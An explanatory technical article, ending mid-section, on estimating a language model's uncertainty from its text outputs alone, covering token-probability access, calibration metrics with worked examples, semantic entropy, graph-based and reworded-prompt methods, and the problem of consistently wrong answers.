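# Estimating the uncertainty of a particular AI model from its inputs and outputs

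## What does it mean to estimate a model's uncertainty from its outputs alone?

Estimating a language model's uncertainty means giving each answer a number that tracks how likely the answer is to be right. A model can write a false answer as fluently as a true one, so a reader learns little from the wording. Most people and companies use the strongest models through an interface that takes a text prompt and returns a text reply, so they have to judge how far to trust a reply from the text they send and receive.

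*A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks a model for the lowest temperature on record in Antarctica. The model gives a definite figure and, when asked how confident it is, replies that it is "100% confident", but the figure fails a fact-check. The user can't tell from these two replies how close the model came to giving a different figure. But the user could ask the question again, in the same words or different ones, and compare the replies or show them to a second model. Methods that estimate uncertainty from outputs alone use steps like these.

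### What the interface returns

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a sampling procedure picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Someone with full access, such as a researcher running a downloaded model, can inspect its weights (the numbers set during training), its internal states and the token probabilities.

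Some interfaces offer a middle level of access, keeping the weights private but returning token probabilities with the text. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, describes two settings for this. One returns the logarithm of the probability of each token in the reply (a "logprob"), and the other also returns up to 20 of the most likely alternatives at each position. In an example from Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, the model must label a lukewarm restaurant comment positive, negative or neutral. With logprobs, a user can see how much probability went to the other two labels as well as which one the model chose.

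Black-box access, as Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, define it, stops at the outputs. They put token probabilities on the far side of the line, together with internal states. The loss is considerable. With token probabilities, a single reply already yields a score, because their product is the probability that the model would write exactly that text:

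C(x, s) = p(s₁ | x) × p(s₂ | s₁, x) × p(s₃ | s₁, s₂, x) × …

where x is the question and s₁, s₂, s₃ are the tokens of the reply. That is a probability of wording and not of truth, but it costs nothing extra. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, list several dozen methods by the access they need. Every method in their list that varies the model's parameters or trains several copies of it needs to get inside the model. What remains for the black-box user is mostly the comparison of several replies.

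By late 2026 the middle level of access had become largely unavailable for the leading commercial models. For example, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, developers could get token probabilities from that model only with its reasoning effort (the amount of working it does before it replies) set to "none", which was the default. *Using GPT-6* keeps this condition, but GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model, and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" setting. Developers who want token probabilities from this family therefore have to use GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna with reasoning switched off.

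Google has also stopped returning logprobs from its newest models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no logprobs when Gemini 2.5 Flash did, and the reply was that 3.X models no longer return them, by design. In an earlier thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reported that requests which had worked until that day now produced an error. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, offers a layer that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software, but *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, from Anthropic's documentation, says that this layer ignores the logprobs setting. It raises no error, so a developer may not notice the omission.

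Providers have also withdrawn some of the controls over sampling, including temperature, which sets how random the choice among tokens is. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave temperature out of their requests. For the preceding model, the page *Claude Fable 5.1* from AWS, Amazon's cloud service, lists 1.0 as the only permitted value. OpenAI's GPT-6 models don't accept the setting when reasoning is on. A user can still ask the same question ten times and compare the replies. But many methods, as Wang and Zhang describe them, measure the spread of those replies and then take the answer itself from a separate run at low temperature. Where the provider fixes the temperature, the user can't do that last run, so the answer they act on is another random draw.

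### Uncertainty, confidence and difficulty

People use the word "uncertainty" for several quantities that can come apart. An uncertainty score, U(x), belongs to a question x and rises as the model's answers to that question become less settled. A confidence score, C(x, y), belongs to one answer y and rises with the estimated chance that this answer is correct. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, give entropy as a standard example of the former:

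U(x) = −Σ p(y | x) log p(y | x)

The sum runs over the possible answers. It is zero when the model always gives the same answer and grows as the probability spreads out.

Suppose a model is asked many times for the capital of Australia and answers "Canberra" 95% of the time and "Sydney" 5% of the time. The entropy, using base-2 logarithms, is 0.29 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split, so the uncertainty is low. But if a user receives the reply "Sydney", confidence in that reply should also be low. Liu and colleagues point out that this combination of low uncertainty and low confidence is common in text generation, where the reply is usually sampled at random and may not be the most likely one. Conversely, a model asked for any prime number below 100 might spread its replies evenly over all 25 of them, giving an entropy of 4.6 bits even though every reply is right.

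Shorinwa and colleagues report that much of the field treats uncertainty and lack of confidence as interchangeable, and they do the same for simplicity. Wang and Zhang define the two separately but convert every score to a confidence score to compare methods. This conversion preserves the order of the cases, which is enough for some purposes, but it does not by itself produce a probability. For example, an entropy of 0.29 bits does not mean a 71% chance of being right.

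A question's general difficulty can be estimated from the records of many models by computing how often they get it wrong. That figure is the same whichever model is answering, so it can't explain why one model gets the question right and another gets it wrong. A user needs to know how likely the target model, the one that produced the answer on the screen, is to be wrong on this input. General difficulty is evidence about that, often good evidence, but a method that captures nothing else would produce the same estimate for a weak model and a strong one.

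### Chance and missing knowledge

A model's answers can vary because the question has no settled answer, or because the model does not know the answer. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric. Shorinwa and colleagues give the examples of a fair coin toss and tomorrow's temperature, which no amount of training data would make certain. Ambiguous questions also create aleatoric uncertainty. Even a perfect model could not settle on one answer to "What is the capital of this country?", an example from Liu and colleagues, until somebody named the country.

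Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so more knowledge reduces it. When Shorinwa and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, for the digit in the seventh decimal place of the square root of 2, it answered 6, but the correct digit is 5. Nothing about the question is random, and more training on such problems would remove the error.

A user needs to clarify an ambiguous question, but needs a source or a calculator to fill a gap in the model's knowledge. The two problems can look alike from the outside. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, a model asked about the side effects of a new experimental drug may vary its replies both because several answers are plausible and because it has seen no reliable data. Ou and colleagues call the twofold division "too crude" for language models and instead trace variation to four sources: the wording of the input, the learned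 parameters, the token probabilities and the procedure that picks tokens. A black-box user can test the effect of changing the wording, but mostly sees the other three effects combined, especially if the provider has fixed the temperature.

### Scoring the scores

Testing any of these numbers requires a rule for deciding which answers were right. Liu and colleagues call this rule a correctness function, which takes a question and a reply and returns a verdict. For multiple-choice questions the rule is trivial. For free text, researchers use human markers, a second language model as judge, or word overlap with a reference answer, and the choice can change an experiment's conclusions. Even the Antarctic question needs a rule for whether a figure rounded to the nearest degree counts as correct.

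Given verdicts on which answers are right, a confidence score can be good in two separate ways. Discrimination is how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the observed frequency of right answers. Of all answers with confidence q, a fraction q should be right.

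Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. It groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and its outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower values are better for both measures.

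Take twenty answers from one model:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

The ECE is half of 0.2 plus half of 0, which is 0.10. For the Brier score, each right answer at 0.9 contributes 0.01 and each wrong one 0.81. At 0.6, they contribute 0.16 and 0.36. The total is 4.90 across twenty answers, so the Brier score is 0.245. For AUROC, the 13 right answers and 7 wrong ones make 91 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 28 pairs and ties in 45. Ties count as half, so AUROC is (28 + 22.5) / 91, or about 0.55.

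An average gap of ten points would be tolerable for many purposes, but the ranking is barely better than chance. Giving all twenty answers a confidence of 0.65, the model's overall accuracy, would lower the ECE to 0 and the Brier score to about 0.23, with an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The confidences would then be perfectly calibrated on these answers but useless for identifying the wrong ones.

The opposite failure occurs if, for example, every right answer gets a score of 0.2 and every wrong one gets 0.1, which gives an AUROC of 1 but an ECE above 0.55. This failure is easier to repair, because recalibration (fitting a function that turns raw scores into probabilities) can correct the scores without changing their order, whereas a function that preserves the order cannot improve a bad ranking.

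Twenty answers are also far too few for a real test. One more right answer in the top group would have cut the ECE from 0.10 to 0.05.

### What the estimates are for

Wang and Zhang list the main uses of uncertainty estimates. When confidence is low, a system can decline to answer, send the answer for an outside check, pass the question to a stronger model, or hand it to a person. It can also use more computation on the questions where its confidence seems lowest. Shorinwa and colleagues add the case of a robot that stops to ask for human guidance.

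These uses do not all need the same property. A reviewer with time to check fifty answers a day only needs the answers ranked by how doubtful they are. A fixed rule about when to check needs probabilities. If an undetected error costs five times as much as a check, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 0.2. In the example, the answers marked 0.9 have a stated error chance of 0.1, so they would go unchecked. Their real error rate is 0.3, so leaving one unchecked costs, on average, one and a half times as much as checking it. The scores are also little help in ranking the same twenty answers, since keeping only the ten marked 0.9 would discard half of them to raise accuracy from 65% to 70%.

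## How does disagreement among repeated answers measure uncertainty?

A user who sees only a model's text can learn something about the probabilities behind it by asking the same question several times. A consistency measure scores the disagreement among the replies. The user draws m replies, compares them in pairs for meaning, groups or weights them according to those comparisons, and computes the score from the result.

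In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues set out the version of semantic entropy that many later methods build on. Three of them had proposed the measure a year earlier, using token probabilities. The *Nature* paper added a version that needs only the text of the replies.

Suppose a fairly weak model answers the earlier question about Australia's capital ten times, in varying words. Six replies name Canberra, three name Sydney and one names Melbourne. The scores below all use these ten replies.

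### From ten replies to three meanings

Repeated answers need to be compared by meaning rather than exact wording. "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" are different strings with the same meaning. If all ten replies named the same city but each was worded differently, counting identical strings would give the highest possible uncertainty.

Most methods therefore use an entailment model, a separate and usually much smaller model that takes two texts and estimates whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Farquhar and colleagues treat two replies as having the same meaning only if each entails the other. They include the question in the comparison because "Paris" means the same as "The capital of France is Paris" only when it is read as an answer to a question such as "What is the capital of France?"

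Comparing embeddings is an alternative that takes less computation. An embedding model turns each reply into a list of numbers, and the angle between two lists measures how similar the texts are. Wang and Zhang warn that replies can be similar overall and still differ in a crucial detail. The same weakness is easier to see in plain word overlap. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" share five of their seven distinct words, an overlap of 0.71, although they can't both be true.

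Farquhar and colleagues group the replies by taking them in order and comparing each one with the first member of every existing group. A reply joins a group if it matches that member, and starts a new group if it matches none. This shortcut assumes that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. Entailment models don't guarantee this, so the order of the replies can affect the groups. The replies in the Australian example form clear groups of six, three and one.

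### Majority share and semantic entropy

The simplest score is the majority share, the fraction of replies in the largest group, which is 0.6 here. It would also be 0.6 if the other four replies had named four different cities. Discrete semantic entropy takes the smaller groups into account:

U(x) = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, where pₖ = nₖ / m

Here nₖ is the number of replies in group k. The three groups contribute 0.3065, 0.3612 and 0.2303, which add up to 0.898 nats (one nat, the unit used with natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits). With ten replies, the score ranges from 0, when all agree, to 2.30, when all differ. If the four dissenting replies had named four different cities, the score would have been 1.23.

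Farquhar and colleagues designed the measure to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that another random draw could have produced a different one. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right variant of the protein KRAS and sometimes a wrong one, under identical instructions. The measure can't detect an error that the model repeats every time, because a model that gave the same wrong answer in all ten replies, such as Sydney, would score zero.

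"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of six models and five question sets, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google queries and primary-school arithmetic. The study sampled ten answers per question and used their semantic entropy to predict whether a separate answer, drawn at low temperature, was wrong. The average AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' internal states. A version of semantic entropy that used only the answers' text performed about as well as the one that used token probabilities. All six models were small or old by today's standards, so these figures may not carry over to current systems.

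### Checking one answer against the others

Semantic entropy is an uncertainty score, so it gives the same number to a user who received "Canberra" and a user who received "Melbourne". Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, instead score one particular reply, sentence by sentence, by comparing it with N further replies to the same prompt:

S(i) = (1/N) Σ P(contradiction | rᵢ, Sₙ)

Here rᵢ is the i-th sentence of the reply under test and Sₙ is the n-th of the other replies. An entailment model supplies the probability, leaving out the "neutral" outcome. If one of the ten Australian replies is under test and the other nine are the samples, a "Canberra" reply conflicts with four of the nine and scores 0.44. A "Sydney" reply conflicts with seven and scores 0.78, and the "Melbourne" reply conflicts with all nine and scores 1.

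Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. Annotators checked the 1,908 sentences and found errors in 73% of them. The researchers then drew 20 more passages for each prompt and measured how well each method picked out the accurate sentences, using the area under the precision–recall curve, on which random guessing would score 27. GPT-3's token probabilities scored 54. The entailment version of SelfCheckGPT scored 66, and a version that asked a language model whether each sample supported the sentence scored 67. In this experiment, comparing a reply with the text of 20 others therefore identified accurate sentences better than using the reply's token probabilities.

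Even a crude variant that used only the word in each sentence that was rarest across the samples did fairly well, scoring 58. *SelfCheck-Eval*, a later framework, develops this idea by counting near-synonyms as the same word.

### Replies as a graph

Grouping forces a yes-or-no decision about every pair. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, keep the degrees of similarity and treat the replies as points in a network. The link between replies i and j has a weight wᵢⱼ between 0 and 1, which is the average of the similarity in the two directions. The degree of a reply, dⱼ, is the sum of its weights to all m replies, itself included. From this they define an uncertainty score for the question and a confidence score for each reply:

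U_Deg = Σ (m − dⱼ) / m²

C_Deg(j) = dⱼ / m

In the Australian example, two replies have a similarity of 1 if they are in the same group and 0 if they are not. Each of the six Canberra replies therefore has degree 6, each of the three Sydney replies has degree 3, and the Melbourne reply has degree 1. The degrees add up to 46, so the uncertainty is (100 − 46) / 100 = 0.54. This is also the chance that two randomly picked replies disagree, if the same reply can be picked twice. The confidence scores are 0.6 for each Canberra reply, 0.3 for each Sydney reply and 0.1 for the Melbourne reply.

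A further measure estimates how many separate meanings there are. It uses a matrix called the normalised graph Laplacian, L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2), where I is the identity matrix, W holds the weights and D holds the degrees on its diagonal. The uncertainty is a sum over the eigenvalues λₖ of L:

U_EigV = Σ max(0, 1 − λₖ)

Each group with no links to the rest produces exactly one eigenvalue of 0, which adds 1 to the sum. In the example, the other seven eigenvalues are all 1 and add nothing, so the score is 3. When the links are partial, the score may not be a whole number. Lin and colleagues report a score slightly above 2 for ten replies to a question about the band Pink Floyd, and almost 6 for a more scattered set about the cause of a singer's death.

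Eccentricity uses the eigenvectors of the same matrix. The first few of them give every reply a position vⱼ in space, with similar replies close together, and the score measures how far the replies lie from their average position v̄:

U_Ecc = √(Σ ‖vⱼ − v̄‖²)

With three eigenvectors, the example's eccentricity is √2, or about 1.41. Each reply's distance from the centre is 0.26 for Canberra, 0.48 for Sydney and 0.95 for Melbourne, and its confidence score is the negative of that distance. Wang and Zhang calculate eccentricity by averaging the distances instead, which gives 0.39 for the same replies, so eccentricity scores from different software may not be comparable.

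The scores respond differently to the sizes of the groups:

| Score | Groups of 8, 1, 1 | Groups of 6, 3, 1 | Groups of 4, 3, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority share | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Semantic entropy (nats) | 0.64 | 0.90 | 1.09 |
| Degree | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Eigenvalue sum | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Eccentricity | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

When the groups are this clearly separated, the eigenvalue sum and eccentricity depend only on the number of groups. Most users would trust a model more if it gave one answer eight times out of ten rather than four, but these two scores are the same in both cases if the number of groups is the same.

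The graph measures are more useful when meanings overlap. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some replies gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". Their method put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation. Suppose six replies give the year, three give the full date and one gives a different year. Semantic entropy is 0.898 again, because it treats the year and the full date as unrelated answers. But the full date entails the year, though not the reverse, so averaging the two directions gives a similarity of 0.5. This lowers the degree score from 0.54 to 0.36 and the eigenvalue sum from 3 to 2.3.

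Lin and colleagues tested these measures with 20 replies per question on four models, including GPT-3.5. On trivia questions, the accuracy of LLaMA, an early open model from Meta, was 62% overall and around 90% on the half of the questions with the lowest degree scores. The three graph measures performed about equally well, and how similarity between replies was defined mattered more. Defining it by whether replies entailed each other worked better than defining it by whether they avoided contradiction. For example, when asked why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating, a model gave replies such as "a large flock of birds" and "because they were", which don't contradict each other but don't agree either.

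### Kernel language entropy

Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, combine the entropy with the graph. They link replies by entailment, giving half weight to "neutral" verdicts, and compute K = e^(−tL), where L is now the plain Laplacian D − W. This matrix describes how heat would spread through the network in time t if it started at one reply and flowed along the links. After rescaling K so that its eigenvalues λᵢ add up to 1, they take the entropy of those eigenvalues:

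U_KLE = −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ

In the Australian example, heat can't pass from one city to another. Once it has spread evenly inside each group, the eigenvalues are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and seven zeros, and the score is 0.898, the same as semantic entropy. Nikitin and colleagues prove that a suitable matrix can reproduce semantic entropy for any grouping. If some links join the groups, heat passes between them and the score is lower. The time t has to suit the network, because at t = 0 every reply counts as a separate meaning and the score is 2.30, while after a very long time any connected network scores 0.

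Across 60 combinations of model and question set, this method beat the earlier measures more often than not. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, its AUROC was 0.84 on trivia questions, compared with 0.77 for discrete semantic entropy, and 0.76 on arithmetic problems, compared with 0.63. With Falcon 40B on Google queries, the two methods scored 0.76 and 0.77, a difference within the margin of error.

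Many variants have followed. Wang and Zhang describe one that drops the groups and uses pairwise entailment scores directly, one that discounts groups whose members are only loosely similar, and one that looks for a hierarchy of meanings. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) both still evaluate the older graph measures of degree, eigenvalue and eccentricity.

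### Rewording the question

Ten replies to one prompt show how much the answer depends on the random choice of tokens, but not how much it depends on the wording of the question. *SPUQ* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking GPT-3 "Will Jay-Z reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar?" GPT-3 gave the wrong answer, "no", with a probability of 92%, so repeated sampling would have returned "no" about nine times in ten. But when the question was reworded in four ways, two of the replies were "yes", with probabilities of 83% and 94%.

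Their method sends the original prompt x₀ and k altered versions, then measures how well the new replies match the original reply y₀:

C = Σ wᵢ s(y₀, yᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

Here, s is the similarity between two texts, and the weight wᵢ is the similarity between the altered prompt and the original, so a paraphrase less similar to the original counts less. In the Jay-Z example, half of the new replies match, and the confidence is 0.50. Besides paraphrasing, Gao and colleagues tried adding meaningless characters, changing the general instructions given with the question, and changing the temperature. Paraphrasing gave the best calibration in more than half of their comparisons.

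The method halved expected calibration error on average across five models and four sets of questions. On a news summarisation task, the error for GPT-3 was 0.214, compared with 0.393 for repeated sampling from one prompt. Part of this gain may come just from making the replies more varied. The models were overconfident, so anything that lowers agreement also lowers the inflated scores, and raising the temperature alone reduced the error too. The correlation between confidence and accuracy also improved, which is better evidence that rewording adds information. The method depends on paraphrases that keep the meaning, but one of the four in the example began "Is it possible that", which slightly changes the question.

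Inverse entropy, a method Wang and Zhang described in 2025, also uses altered prompts, but it compares how similar the prompts are to one another with how similar the replies are to one another. It uses these similarities to estimate the probability of each prompt given its reply, then takes the entropy of those probabilities. The score is high when similarities among the replies don't closely match those among the prompts, which suggests that the replies are changing for reasons unrelated to what the user asked.

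### Long answers

A biography can be right about a person's birthplace and wrong about their career, so one score for the whole text is of limited use. Two samples may also mention different facts without contradicting each other. Methods for long answers therefore split the text into claims and score each one.

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this. Five models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick) answered 500 prompts for biographies and 400 for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. For each prompt, the researchers drew one answer to score and ten more for comparison. Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers into claims, about 25 per answer, and graded the claims against Wikipedia. Because Gemini 2.5 Flash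 was also being tested, the researchers had GPT-4o regrade a sample of the claims, and the two graders agreed on 89% to 92% of them.

The most direct method checks each claim against the ten other answers in full, and its score is the average probability that those answers entail the claim. A graph method pools the claims from all the answers, links every claim to the answers that entail it, and gives high scores to claims near the centre of the network. A question method, based on the one Farquhar and colleagues used for biographies, turns each claim into a question, asks the model that question several times, and measures whether the new replies agree. The costs in this table follow from the researchers' formulas for an answer with 25 claims:

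| Method | Extra model calls | Comparisons | AUROC, biographies | AUROC, science and geography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim against full answers | 11 | 250 | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Graph of claims | 31 | 750 | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Claim turned into a question | 176 | 125 | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

The graph method did better in eight of the ten combinations of model and question set, but always by less than 0.01, which hardly justifies three times the work. The question method needed the most model calls and was the least accurate. Bouchard and colleagues explain this with the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor". The natural question is what her profession was, but she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so correct replies can differ. Farquhar and colleagues had earlier got better results using units larger than single claims.

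Scoring whole sentences took less computation but was less accurate, partly because one sentence can mix true and false claims. The AUROC was no higher than 0.72 for any model.

Software can also use claim scores to edit an answer. When Bouchard and colleagues dropped the lower-scoring half of the claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, accuracy rose from 72% to about 90%. But the reader loses half the content, and can't see where the model was unsure unless the software also shows the original.

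### Cost, errors and noise

Ten replies cost about ten times as much as one, and take longer unless the user can send the requests in parallel. If the model reasons at length before replying, the user pays for that reasoning each time. An agent can't safely repeat actions such as sending an email just to measure uncertainty. Checking whether each of ten replies entails each of the others takes 90 judgments, though a small model can make these cheaply.

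Several experiments suggest that about five replies provide most of the benefit. Bouchard and colleagues found that going from one comparison answer to three raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.07, and that going beyond five usually added less than 0.01. Gao and colleagues found that gains leveled off at about five altered prompts. When Manakul and colleagues cut their samples from 20 to 4, the correlation with human judgments of whole passages fell only from 0.78 to 0.76.

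These are averages over many questions, and the score for a single question can still be badly off. Suppose a model's main answer has a probability of 0.8. Five samples will all give that answer 33% of the time (0.8⁵), and the entropy will then be 0, the same as for a model that never varies. This happens 11% of the time with ten samples and about 1% with twenty. Five identical replies don't even rule out a probability as low as 0.55, since they would still occur about 5% of the time.

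Small samples also produce many ties. Five replies allow only seven combinations of group sizes, from one group of five to five groups of one, so semantic entropy has only seven possible values. If a reviewer ranks a thousand answers by uncertainty, several hundred may score exactly zero, and the score can't order them.

Errors by the entailment model add to the noise. In the Australian example, wrongly separating one of the six Canberra replies from the others raises the entropy from 0.90 to 1.17, while wrongly merging Canberra with Sydney lowers it to 0.33. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 as the entailment model because its judgments agreed well with human raters', but the BSkyB dates show that the right grouping can depend on what the user wants to know.

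Temperature matters because all these methods need replies that vary. Lin et al. note that their scores become meaningless at a temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. An interface that fixes the temperature at 1 is less of a problem, since Farquhar et al., Nikitin et al. and Manakul et al. all sampled at that setting. A user of such an interface can't generate a separate low-temperature answer, but can instead take a reply from the largest group and score it by its agreement with the other replies, as the degree measure does. The user also can't vary the temperature the way Gao et al. did, but can still reword the question.

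## Can a model be consistently wrong, and can other models reveal it?

No consistency measure can tell a repeated wrong answer from a repeated right one, as the "Sydney" example shows for semantic entropy. Suppose a model gives the right answer to one question 95% of the time and the same wrong answer to another question 95% of the time, and that in each case the other 5% of replies all give one alternative answer. Semantic entropy is 0.20 nats for both questions, and the degree score is 0.095 for both. A cleverer formula wouldn't help, because these measures use only the pattern of agreement, which is the same for both questions.

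The argument rests on three premises, which are that the score depends only on agreement among replies, that the replies all come from the target model, and that they are independent replies to one prompt. A method that can tell the two questions apart must drop at least one of these premises. Some methods reword the question or add earlier answers to the prompt, so the replies are no longer independent replies to one prompt. Others compare the target's replies with those of other models. Others use information other than agreement, either by asking the target how sure it is or by training a second model to predict its errors.

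Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, estimated how much a better formula could help while keeping all three premises. They trained a small neural network on answers already marked right or wrong to predict errors from the entailment scores among a model's replies. On two question sets and three models, the best existing measure performed nearly as well as the network in every case. A larger network might do somewhat better, but it would still give the same prediction for any two questions whose replies show identical patterns of entailment.

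### How common stable errors are

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if 15 sampled replies all have the same meaning as the model's wrong main answer. They tested semantic entropy on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using science and trivia questions. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for wrong answers that varied between samples, but 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors. The score can fall below 0.5 because some right answers vary a little, while self-consistent errors, by definition, don't.

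Across Qwen and Llama models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, Tan and colleagues found that errors that varied between samples became much rarer with size, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or rose slightly. As models improve, resampling may therefore miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

On hard questions, a large share of a model's consistent answers can be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs by 53 students who drew 50 replies per question from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's replies agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but no less accurate. In a small check on 48 of the questions, the newer Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong on 36% of its high-agreement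 answers.

Some of this agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer on only 35% of 48 questions, and GPT-4.1 on 56%. A few of the answer keys also looked doubtful, so not every "error" was the model's. A black-box user can also shuffle the options to check, as with rewording, whether a stable answer depends on the prompt.

### Ambiguity or ignorance?

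Consistency measures also don't show why replies differ. Ten replies to "Name an Australian city" might split six, three and one, like the earlier replies about the capital, and all ten could be right. Both sets would get the same score, although the model lacks knowledge only in the case of the capital.

In 2024 Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed separating the two cases by feeding answers back into the prompt. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025), which adapts their method to computer code, describes the steps. The user collects a reply, appends it to the original prompt and asks again. After grouping the replies by meaning, the user estimates how often each pair of first and second answers occurs, and computes the mutual information between them:

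I = Σ p(a, b) ln [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Here a is the meaning of the first answer and b is the meaning of the second. The result is 0 if the first answer does not influence the second.

The method assumes, roughly, that the right answers to a question don't depend on what somebody has already answered. *Rethinking LLM Uncertainty* (Feng, Htut and colleagues, 2024) calls this assumption "ground truth independence". It implies that if putting an answer in the prompt changes how a model responds, the model must not have learned the right spread of answers.

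Suppose a model splits its replies evenly between two answers. If it still does so after one of its own replies is added to the prompt, the mutual information between the first reply and the second is 0, which suggests that the question has two good answers. If it repeats the added answer 90% of the time, the mutual information is 0.37 nats, which suggests ignorance. Ordinary resampling gives an entropy of 0.69 nats in both cases.

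The assumption can fail when a model avoids repetition. If asked to name an Australian city when "Sydney" is already in the prompt, it may choose another city, which raises the score even though the model doesn't lack knowledge. The method also does little to detect stable errors, because mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the first answer. It is therefore at most 0.20 nats for the two 95% questions and 0 for an answer that never changes. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) note in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* that the method's reported gains come mainly from questions with several right answers, with little benefit where there is only one.

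### Several questions about one fact

Feng and colleagues suggest a more hopeful explanation for some stable errors, which is that the model has stored the right answer but gives a wrong one because of how the question is worded. Their method, DiverseAgentEntropy, writes several questions that all require the same fact. For Australia's capital, one question might ask which city the national government sits in, and another might ask how far the capital is from Sydney.

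Five copies of the target model each answer one of the questions, including the original. Each copy then sees the question and answer of another copy that disagrees with it about the original question, and either keeps its answer or revises it. The rounds stop when all the copies agree, when every copy has kept its answer for two rounds, or when a limit is reached. Copies that changed their minds often count for less:

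wⱼ = (R − rⱼ + 1) / Σ (R − rₖ + 1)

R is the number of rounds and rⱼ is how many times copy j changed its answer. The uncertainty score is the entropy of the weighted final answers. Suppose that after three rounds, four copies answer Canberra, having changed their answers 0, 0, 1 and 1 times, and the fifth answers Sydney after two changes. Canberra gets a weight of 14/16, or 0.875, and the entropy is 0.38 nats. With equal weights, it would be 0.50 nats.

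The experiments used Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, both now old, on questions about well-known and obscure subjects, false premises, common misconceptions and recent facts. Overall, the method's AUROC was 0.833 on Claude, compared with 0.792 for semantic entropy, and 0.713 on Llama, compared with 0.694. The gain on Claude was largest for recent facts, where the method scored 0.836 and the best alternative 0.719. Both the varied questions and the discussion contributed. The method used more replies, since five copies talking for four rounds produce 25, while the consistency measures used five. But samples beyond the first five usually add little, so the extra replies alone probably don't explain the gain.

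There is also some direct evidence for the explanation. Feng and colleagues found that on questions where all five copies ended with the right answer, 19% of the first-round answers had been wrong. However, the proof that the method converges on the truth assumes that the model knows the answer. On 50 questions whose answers the model did not know, the copies settled on "I don't know" in 54% of cases, failed to agree in 36%, and agreed on a wrong answer, which the method does not detect, in 10%.

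The discussion also changes the answers being scored. It fully corrected 18% of Claude's wrong answers and 27% of Llama's, and made some right ones worse. The final entropy therefore applies to the answer that the copies reach together, and the model's first replies have a different error rate.

### Asking other models

If the target model has a fact wrong, rewording the question won't reveal the error, but another model may have the fact right. *SAC3* (2023) was an early method that combined reworded questions with answers from a second model. Xue and colleagues later found a way to do this without consulting the second model, or verifier, every time.

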